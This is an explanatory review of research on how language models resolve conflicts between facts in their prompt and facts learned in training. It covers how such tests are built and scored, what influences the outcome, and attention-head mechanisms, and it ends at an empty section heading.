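# When a language model's training and its input disagree: internal conflict, detection and consequences

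## What it means for a model's training and its input to disagree

A large language model is a neural network that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. When it answers a question, it can draw on two sources. One is its weights, the numbers set during training, which encode many facts about the world. The other is its input, which includes the question and any documents, instructions or earlier conversation that come with it. These sources sometimes contradict each other, and researchers often study such conflicts with simple prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts on this pattern by pairing countries with other countries' capitals.

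A model whose training data mentioned Poland often enough will continue "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" without further help from the prompt. What a model can answer from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge, because the weights are also called parameters, or memory for short. Context is all the text the model has in front of it when it answers, which here is the false sentence and the question. A context-memory conflict occurs when the two support different answers, as when context supports London and memory supports Warsaw. The "memory" feature of some chatbots counts as context because it pastes saved notes about a user into the prompt.

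In the Poland example the model's memory is right, but in other cases the prompt is right and the memory is wrong. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) reran the capital-city experiments on 31 models, and their paper, *Memory vs. Context?*, gives an example of memory that is out of date. Argentina were men's football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. If a model's training ended before that match, its memory is outdated and a prompt that reports the result is correct. Memory can also be wrong from the start. In an example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a model recalled Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*. The producer was Otto Preminger, and the passage that contradicted the model's memory was correct.

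The definition doesn't settle whether a model should follow its training or its input. In the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) trace context-memory conflicts to two main causes, changes in the world after training and misinformation that someone puts into the context. The model should normally follow the context in the first case and resist it in the second. They object that the proposed remedies have opposite aims because they do not separate the two causes. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) accepts this and pursues both aims, making models rely more on memory when the context is misleading and more on context when the memory is out of date.

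### Neighbouring kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues distinguish context-memory conflict from two other kinds. In an inter-context conflict, two parts of the context contradict each other. This is common in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for documents and pastes them into the prompt. For example, one web page might give Poland's capital as London and another as Warsaw. Even a model with no memory of Poland would face that problem. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights hold inconsistent versions of a fact, so the model answers differently when someone rewords the question. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to inconsistent training data, and cite work in which even GPT-4 was inconsistent on 13% of commonsense questions.

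*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that an experimenter can control a context-memory conflict to some extent by changing the context, but cannot control an intra-memory conflict this way. This probably helps explain why far more work exists on context-memory conflicts.

In practice, these kinds of conflict overlap. If a model has learned the answer "Warsaw" and its input includes two web pages that disagree, the model has an inter-context and a context-memory conflict at once. Repairs can also turn one kind into another. Engineers who edit the weights to replace an outdated fact may change the answer to one phrasing of a question but not to others. If the model's memory is unstable, it is hard to say what the context contradicts, which matters a good deal for experimental design.

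Terminology varies between papers. *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark, splits the field into "retrieved" conflicts and "embedded" conflicts, which are conflicts within memory. "Semantic conflict" has no fixed technical meaning. *ConflictBank* uses it for ambiguity caused by words with several senses. *I Know, but I Don’t Know!* (Koo, Kim and Lim, 2026) uses it for a clash between an assigned persona and what the user says. For example, the system's instructions describe a user who likes to play with dolls, and the user then says they dislike dolls. The persona and the user's statement are both in the context, so under Xu's scheme this clash is closer to an inter-context conflict than to the Poland case.

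### From the prompt to a city name

Nearly all of the models in this literature are transformers, and explanations of what happens inside them refer to a few main parts. The description here follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name may be a single token, while others are split. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) gives "Washington" as an example of a word that becomes two tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Pythia-1.4B, one of the small open models whose internals Yu and colleagues studied,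 has 24 layers.

A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes something and adds the result:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{MLP}_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every part of the network reads from it and writes to it.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, 16 per layer in Pythia-1.4B. A head copies information from other positions to the current one. It gives each position $j$, up to and including the current one, a weight $a_{i,j}$, with the weights adding up to 1, and then writes

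$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

into the stream, where $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that training has fixed and that determines which information gets copied. Heads can look back but never ahead. In the Poland prompt, then, the vector at the first "Poland" cannot contain anything about London, because "London" comes later. The conflict begins at the token "London", and the second "Poland", in the question, is the first mention of the country that the false claim can affect.

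After attention comes the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call the feed-forward network. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the MLP works on each position separately and that only attention moves information between positions. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of the MLP as a kind of lookup table, in which part of the block detects a pattern in the incoming vector and, when the pattern is present, another part adds an associated vector to the stream. At "Poland", the added vector might include something that favours "Warsaw".

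Attention heads can carry remembered facts as well as information from the context, so it is too simple to equate attention with context and MLPs with memory. The model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, just after "A", and attention heads have to move information about London there. They also have to move any fact that the MLPs retrieved at "Poland". Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention heads did extract remembered facts from the subject of a sentence.

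At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix and obtains a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "London" is 2 higher than that of "Warsaw", "London" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "Warsaw" to be the next token, whatever the other tokens' logits are. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

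The final vector is the sum of everything the heads and MLPs added, so each logit is also a sum, if we ignore a rescaling step that the equations above leave out. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a single head contributed directly to the logits for London and Warsaw.

### How researchers build a conflict test

To show that a model followed the context against its memory, researchers first need to know that it had a memory, so they collect its closed-book answer, the one it gives with no supporting text. Xie and colleagues did this for eight models with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. GPT-4 answered 50.8% correctly and 48.7% wrongly. ChatGPT replied "Unknown" to 11.0%. Xie and colleagues discarded the "Unknown" replies but kept the wrong answers, because a false belief is also stored in the weights and a passage can contradict it. Tighidet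 and colleagues keep false memories for the same reason. They also remove questions whose wording gives away the answer, such as where Princeton University Press has its headquarters.

Researchers who don't first check what a model recalls can mistake ignorance for faithfulness to the context. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 31 models for facts without any contradicting statement. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors. When the prompt contradicted the facts, the smaller models almost never gave the true author either, so a naive count would have scored them as remarkably faithful to the context, even though they had no conflict to resolve. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so their behaviour on the Poland prompt does reflect a conflict between what they learned and what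 the prompt says. Because models recall different facts, a test set that suits one may include items that create no conflict for another, which is why Xu and colleagues advise selecting the items afresh for each model.

A single closed-book answer may be a fluke of wording, so the second step is to check that it is stable. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) count an answer as memory only if the model gives it under every phrasing they try and also rejects the alternative. They are this strict partly because models tend to agree with any claim in a question, a form of sycophancy. They regard the result as a lower bound on what the model has stored. Xie and colleagues instead have the model write out the background to its own answer, then give it that text as evidence and ask again. The answer should stay the same, but on PopQA, Llama2-70B changed its answer in 2.3% of cases and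 Vicuna-33B in 16.6%. Xie and colleagues also excluded those questions.

The classic way to create a contradiction is entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their procedure takes a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer, and replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another name. For example, replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the First World War produces the claim that the United States declared war on Taiwan. The replacement is usually of the same type (a place for a place, a person for a person), but it can also be an alias of the original answer, a name of chosen popularity, or something nonsensical, like a date in place of a person. Much of the later literature uses their altered version of Natural Questions, a collection of real search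 queries, under the name NQ-Swap.

Substitution is easy, but it makes some passages less fluent. Human graders found 84% of the same-type replacements fluent, against 98% of the original passages. The bigger problem is that substitution leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Xie and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. A model that answers "Washington" may be relying on its training or on the rest of the sentence. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer, and used a second model to confirm that the passage supported it. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* includes both one-sentence substitutions and coherent counterfactual paragraphs in its dataset, ParaConflict.

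Researchers also choose how believable to make the contradiction. Tighidet and colleagues use replacements to which the model assigns very low probability, so that a false answer such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan" cannot have come from memory. Sun and colleagues deliberately vary plausibility. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, one passage explains them by the planet's gravity and another by a dance party. Results from differently built contradictions are not directly comparable, which accounts for part of the disagreement in this field.

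The last step is to classify the replies. On the Poland prompt, Yu and colleagues search the model's free-form reply for "London" or "Warsaw". This works tolerably for small models that name one city and stop, but it fails on a reply such as "Warsaw, although the text says London". Xie and colleagues avoid that problem by using multiple choice with an "Uncertain" option. Fouilhé and colleagues run the word search and also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two names. The two methods mostly agreed.

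Some replies match neither answer. Longpre and colleagues count these as "other" and leave them out of their main measure, the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies with the original answer and $p_s$ the share with the substitute. The context-following rate is simply $p_s$, the share of all conflict prompts on which the model gives the answer that the context supports. The two can tell different stories. Suppose that out of 100 replies 40 follow the context, 20 follow memory and 40 are something else. The memorization ratio is 33%, which sounds like a model that mostly reads what it gets, yet it followed the context less than half the time.

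The memorization ratio is also less reliable if the check on memory is weak. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage in view, not closed-book, so it could have read the answers instead of recalling them. This is a small concern for questions from the model's own training set, because it had seen those answers, and the ratio there was 29.5%. On questions whose answers never appeared in that set, the ratio was 1.5%. Some of that drop may reflect greater reliance on the passage, but some is plausibly due to facts the model never stored.

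## What decides whether the model follows the input or its training

Yu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to answer "Warsaw" despite the false sentence about London, and that all but the smallest answered from memory more often when the country was well known. They tested two families of older models with one kind of fact and one wording. Fouilhé and colleagues varied the models, the kinds of fact and the wording. Their 31 open models range from GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, to Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion. The Pythia and GPT-2 models had only the initial training on large amounts of text. The Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families also include post-trained versions, which their developers trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step. Fouilhé and colleagues paired 218 countries with one another's capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added 1,928 prompts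 about athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages.

### Model size

Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. Across all models and kinds of fact, the Spearman correlation between models' size and how often they did so was 0.53, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.8 for athletes, authors, founders and headquarters, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages.

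Some correlation would appear even if size had no effect on how a model weighs its two sources, because larger models know more.

When nothing contradicted the facts, recall rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest. The correlation was weakest for capitals and official languages, which all but the smallest models can recall. A good part of the size effect therefore probably comes from larger models recalling more facts.

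The rest of the effect does not grow steadily with model size. Among the Pythia models Yu and colleagues tested, the largest, with 2.8 billion weights, used memory most often. Fouilhé and colleagues added versions with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, and both gave the remembered capital less often than the 2.8-billion model, for rare and common countries alike. For countries of medium frequency, the rate fell from 76.5% in the 2.8-billion model to 29.0% in the 6.9-billion model.

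### How common the fact is, and how strong the prior

Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city occurs in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents on which the Pythia models were trained. The models answered from memory more often when the country was more common in the Pile. They also did so when the false city given in the input was more common, so they repeated an obscure capital such as Palikir more readily than Beijing, possibly because they had learned a strong competing fact about Beijing.

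The training data of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 are not public, so Fouilhé and colleagues substituted word frequencies from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia. By their criteria, 17 of the 31 models clearly showed the country effect. Pythia-12B gave the remembered capital in 10.9% of cases for the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% for the most common tenth. The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.07.

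The result for Qwen3-14B is weak evidence. The model gave the remembered capital at most 2.4% of the time in any frequency band, so the rate could hardly vary with frequency. But its base version, which has had only the initial training, used memory in 21% to 32% of cases and showed no upward trend with frequency either. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, against Pythia's 300 billion, may be enough to learn even rare countries well, or that the substitute frequencies may not match those in Qwen3's training data. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

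The probability a model gives to its closed-book answer, often called the strength of its prior, is a more direct sign than frequency of how strongly the model favours that answer. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured its effect with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They gave each model a document containing the answer, which they altered by controlled amounts. When the probability of the closed-book answer was 10 percentage points higher, the model chose the document's answer 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the model and the subject. Over the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, the difference is 10 to 45 points.

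The size of the alteration mattered too. In one case, GPT-4o answered without a document that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg. It switched to 30 mg when given a document with that correct figure, and to 45 mg when the researchers changed the document to 45. When they changed it to 300, GPT-4o went back to 20. The idea of a single "remembered answer" is therefore a simplification, since a model may assign much higher probability to some alternatives than to others.

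News events allow a comparison between strong and absent priors. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote false passages about events before and after the models' training cutoffs. Their standard prompt allowed the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and asked for the answer they believed correct. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of the earlier events and 92.0% of the later ones. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about later events, so most of those cases involve no conflict with a correct memory. The two sets also differ in topic and difficulty, so the gap does not measure the effect of prior strength alone.

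In frontier models, the effect of a subject's popularity seems to depend on whether the model has already answered. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 PopQA questions, sorted by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. When a false sentence preceded the question, GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%, and popularity made almost no difference. When the model had first given its own answer and the next message contradicted it, GPT-5.5 followed the context for 94.6% of the obscure subjects and 71.0% of the popular ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

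Jeripity Venkata concludes that popularity matters once the conversation explicitly includes the model's own answer. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this, because the second message also announced that a new source disagreed, and that warning may have had its own effect. Popularity may not be the best predictor either, since *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact is changeable or disputed predicts persuasion better.

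### How the contradiction is written

Early work suggested that models keep their remembered answers when the input contradicts them. Xie and colleagues showed that this depended heavily on the test. When they swapped one name for another in an otherwise unchanged text, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 mostly kept their remembered answers, despite instructions to use the text. When the researchers instead supplied coherent passages written to support the false answer, the models usually switched to it. The memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when the input contained two such passages and none supporting the remembered answer.

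When the input contained one passage that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it, the ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4's ratio was still 50.3% with two false passages and one supporting passage. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. For some models, though, the order of the passages mattered at least as much. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second.

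The finding about coherent passages has held up well. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 of their models followed the context more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B rose from 39% to 97%, while GPT-2 medium, already at 94%, could gain very little.

It is less clear that coherence itself causes the effect. Fouilhé and colleagues also kept the one-sentence claim and put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia-2.8B this raised context following from 29% to 93%, about as much as a supporting passage might. In Qwen3-4B the same paragraph lowered it by 28 points, and in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3 by 39. Extra text alone therefore can't explain the general result, but it may explain some of it in Pythia.

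Repetition may also matter, because a coherent passage tends to state its false answer more than once. When Fouilhé and colleagues simply repeated the false sentence, every Pythia model followed it in 85% to 97% of cases. Sun and colleagues lengthened a passage that contradicted the model's memory, either by explaining why the two disagreed or by repeating the passage to about the same length. On questions that the model had to answer from the passage, repetition helped at least as much as the explanation.

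A model can repeat a name from its context without using what the context says about it. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-12B preferred the false city in 9% of cases, down from 51%. The smallest Pythia model preferred it in 97% of cases with the "not" and 96% without it, so its high context-following rate mostly reflects copying a name that has just appeared. These prompts also don't identify who is making the claim, such as a user or an expert. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) gives an example in which the answer varies with the claim's stated authority.

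### The wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues then kept the false sentence fixed and varied only the question. With the usual "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" format, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0.0% of cases. This rose to 71.0% when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" and to 95.0% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The researchers report a largest shift of 95 points in their results but 80 in their abstract. The GPT-2 models shifted much less, by 7 to 16 points.

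Perhaps the question-and-answer layout resembles a reading test, while "of course" usually introduces common knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues say they don't know which features of language are responsible. Their result affects how to interpret the missing frequency effect in Qwen3-14B, because they tested for that effect using the wording that brings the model's memory use close to zero.

### Post-training

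Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, but in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests it made only some models follow the context more. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered memory use by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-following versions. Results for individual models and kinds of fact varied more. On book authors, memory use fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 7.2 in Qwen3-14B.

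Fouilhé and colleagues obtained these figures in an unusual setting. To give every model the same input, they left out the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive. They also read only the first ten tokens of each reply, which gave the reasoning models no room to reason.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three other base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They presented the same false facts either in one sentence or in a coherent passage, and measured how often each model followed the context:

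| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much better at rejecting a bare false claim but gave little protection against a paragraph-length one, so someone could still mislead them by writing a few more sentences. Pandere and colleagues describe the added robustness as real but narrow.

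*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), which varies how a prompt expresses a belief, also finds that base models usually follow the context at least as much as their tuned versions do. The notable exception is Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the context 18.1% more. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found that post-training made Qwen3-8B rely less on memory on average. The two studies used different prompts, which suggests that the exception is not just an effect of formatting. Developers use different data and methods for post-training, so there is no strong reason to expect it to shift all models in the same direction.

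### What the task asks for

Sun and colleagues tested six models on the same facts in tasks that call for different sources. A conflict with a model's memory did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence from a passage. But when the models had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted their memory, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when the contradiction was implausible.

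A third task required the model to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. So the source the model was supposed to ignore interfered with its answers, whether that source was the passage or its memory. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not this pattern.

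Some tasks require a model to use both its input and its training. Sun and colleagues gave models one passage that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it, and expected them to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradictions were plausible and 66.6 when they were implausible. The same problem arises when a model grades another model's answers. In one example, a passage said that people can treat toothache at home, and recommended motor oil. The question was only whether home treatment was possible, and the expected answer was yes. One reply repeated the passage, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.90.

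Frontier models can respond strongly to an instruction about which source to use. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentences under two instructions. All five followed the document every time when they were told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it in 6.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.8%, but Llama 4 Maverick still followed it in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

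This looks far better than GPT-5.2's 33.7% in Sun and colleagues' memory task, but the tests differ. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences and an explicit warning, while Sun and colleagues used whole passages. Their plausible contradictions also came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that switched answers was not always factually wrong.

Instructions can also backfire. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that asked models to check whether a passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline. For events before the training cutoff, this raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. A well-written false passage can pass a check for relevance and consistency, and the model, following the prompt, then favors it over memory. GPT-5.1 also did worse with true passages, falling from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly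 because it declined to answer.

To separate the effect of asking for a check from the effect of giving the passage priority, Lai and Huang tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 questions about later events, it produced more false answers than the standard prompt in all five models tested, and adding the check reduced them again. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the check. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, worked much better on the earlier events. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to false ones under the checking prompt, and hardly affected accuracy with true passages.

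### Does a model have a general tendency to trust context?

It is tempting to describe one model as trusting its context and another as relying on its memory. In its simplest form, this claim says that each model has a fixed leaning, to which the circumstances add the same amount for every model:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{context answer})}{P(\text{memory answer})} = t_{\text{model}} + s_{\text{situation}}$$

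Here $t$ is the model's leaning, and $s$ covers the fact, the text, the wording and the instruction. The rates could then vary widely between situations, but a model that followed the context more than another in one situation would do so in all of them.

Which model follows the context most often varies between tests. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests with a single false sentence, the 3-billion instruction-following version of Ministral-3 followed the context in 67% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 49%. With a coherent passage, the figures were 71% and 96%. Jeripity Venkata found a similar reversal. After the models had committed to an answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the contradicting context most often, at 96.0%, and DeepSeek V3 least often, at 53.4%. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, DeepSeek followed the false document six times as often as Gemini. A quarter of DeepSeek's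 replies in the first test gave neither answer, which exaggerates the reversal, but excluding them would raise its rate to only about 72%.

Given the same prompt and the same set of facts, models differ in how often they follow the input rather than their training. Some influences, such as a coherent passage, push nearly all models in the same direction. But a rate measured with one prompt is poor evidence of how the model will behave with another.

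Even under a fixed prompt, how often a model follows wrong documents may not show how much weight it gives documents in general. In Wu and colleagues' tests, when the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. But when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both followed it in 90% of cases.

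## How the two answers compete inside the network

With open models, researchers can follow both answers through the layers and see where one becomes stronger, which the model's reply alone doesn't show. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Competition of Mechanisms* with prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The next word is "Google" if the model copies the statement and "Apple" if it relies on what it learned in training.

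They built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts with false alternatives, using only single-token answers. Most of their analysis concerns GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, but they also checked the results on Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The false answer from the context beat the true one in 96% of cases in GPT-2 and about 70% in Pythia-6.9B. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly attributes the 96% to the true answer, whose share is given elsewhere in the paper as 4%.)

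### One prompt, layer by layer

Their main tool was the logit lens. A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector at any layer and position:

$$\text{logits}_i^{l} = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(x_i^{l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the residual stream, as before, "norm" is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. The result shows which answer would have the higher logit if the network stopped at that layer. The method makes sense because all layers add to the same residual stream, but Ortu and colleagues warn that it can mislead, especially in early layers. A vector there may contain information in a form that $W_U$ can't decode.

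Averaged over GPT-2's prompts, the true answer ("Apple") is strongest at the subject ("iPhone") in the early layers. The first MLP block roughly doubles the true answer's logit at the second mention of the subject, from 0.9 to 1.93. The false answer is strongest at the position of the word "Google". The last position still contains little information about either answer.

Attention heads in later layers then move both answers to the last position. Both logits grow there, from below 1 to around 15, so the model still carries the fact even though the input contradicts it. After the fifth layer, the false answer has the higher logit, and the gap widens towards the final layer.

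### How attention heads tip the balance

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so Ortu and colleagues could also apply the conversion to a single block's output at the last position. This gives the block's contribution to each logit. Their measure is the difference between the two contributions:

$$\Delta = \text{BlockLogit}(\text{Google}) - \text{BlockLogit}(\text{Apple})$$

A block pushes the model towards the context if its $\Delta$ is positive and towards memory if it is negative. A $\Delta$ of 1.3, for example, multiplies the odds of "Google" over "Apple" by about 3.7.

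In GPT-2, $\Delta$ was close to zero in the first five layers. In later layers, attention contributed more than the MLPs. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and measured peaks of about 1.3 for attention blocks and 0.7 for MLP blocks.

The same calculation works for a single head, and a few heads accounted for most of the effect. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed strongly towards "Google". Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, pushed towards "Apple" and supplied about 70% of all the negative contributions in the network. (L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10, counting both from 0.)

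Both groups of heads, including the one that favours "Apple", attend mainly to "Google" rather than to "iPhone", where the fact is strongest. The first group copies "Google" to the last position. L10H7 and L11H10, which favour "Apple", lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head does. They add less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers, so the true answer gains mainly because they lower the logit of "Google".

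To test this causally, Ortu and colleagues multiplied by 5 the attention weight from the last position to "Google" in each of the two heads, which made each head's suppression of "Google" five times as strong. The share of true answers in GPT-2 rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. Removing both heads from GPT-2 lowered its share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

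### Heads that suppress repetition

A head that lowers the logit of "Google" might be reacting to a false statement or just to a word that has already appeared. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads made GPT-2 give the true answer less often, which would not happen if they suppressed only falsehoods. GPT-2 gave the true answer in under 90% of cases when the heads' attention weights were multiplied by 5, and in under 70% when they were multiplied by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at the higher setting, and mostly continued with "the" or "also" when it missed the answer.

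The heads thus suppress copying in general. In Ortu and colleagues' prompts, this favored the true answer only because the word available to copy was false. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already found that L10H7 suppresses copying across text like GPT-2's training data.

Suppressing "Google" also doesn't supply the true answer, "Apple". In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the true answer, because CounterFact has many questions about who makes a product, with subjects like "Nintendo DS Lite" and "Honda Aviator". When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither answer. Much of what looked like recall was probably copying from the subject.

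This also weakens the first step of the trace, in which the model retrieves the fact at the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues found this pattern clearly for cars and computers, where the product name tends to include the company, but not for arts and entertainment. In Pythia-6.9B, they found the fact most strongly at the words that express the relation, such as "was developed by", and did not find it at the subject.

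They also found that many of the prompts did not meet Ortu and colleagues' own criterion, which was to keep only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false statement. GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. So for nearly half the GPT-2 prompts, there was no clear sign that the model remembered a fact that the context could contradict. Correcting this changed the main result very little. On a properly filtered set of 6,098 prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer 5% of the time, and strengthening the two heads raised this to 46%.

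Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", and GPT-2's share of true answers rose to just under 50% without any change to the network. Word-for-word repetition evidently makes copying easy for GPT-2.

### Looking for the same heads in newer models

Dotsinski and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model about the same size as Pythia-6.9B. The logit lens showed almost nothing for either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logits appeared only in the last layer. One head clearly favoured the context, while support for the fact was spread over several heads. Switching off the context-favouring head, or multiplying the attention weights of the two strongest fact-favouring heads by 5, raised the share of true answers only from 15%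 to 22%.

Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama divides this work among more heads or the logit lens misses the heads that matter. The lens measures only what a head adds directly to the final logits, so a head that mainly changes what later heads do can have a small score.

Pandere and colleagues chose heads by calculating how much a small change in each head's output would shift the final difference between the two answers, a method that also captures such indirect effects. They then took the five heads that most favoured the context and replaced their outputs with averages. In the base models, context following on one-sentence conflicts dropped by 83 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B, 41 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 31 in Llama-3.2-3B. Doing the same to five random heads from the upper half of the network changed context following by 3 points or less on average.

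At least one recent Llama model has a small set of influential heads. This doesn't establish whether the 8-billion-parameter model has them too, because the two experiments used different facts and interventions as well as different models. A drop in context following also doesn't show that the model recalled the fact, since it may have produced some other answer.

Heads that favored the remembered answer had less influence. Removing the top five made the base models follow the context 8 to 20 points more often, but in Llama, removing some random sets of heads had as large an effect. Yu and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B, where promoting the remembered answer was harder than promoting the context's. Reversing and slightly shrinking the output of one "memory head" made the model give the context's answer in 88% of cases and the remembered one in 4%.

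Instruction tuning seems to leave these heads in place. Pandere and colleagues compared each base model with its tuned version and found that eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same. The tuned models' greater resistance to bare false claims therefore seems to come from changes in how strongly existing heads act. Findings about heads in a base model may also apply to the tuned version that people use.

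### Heads that change sides

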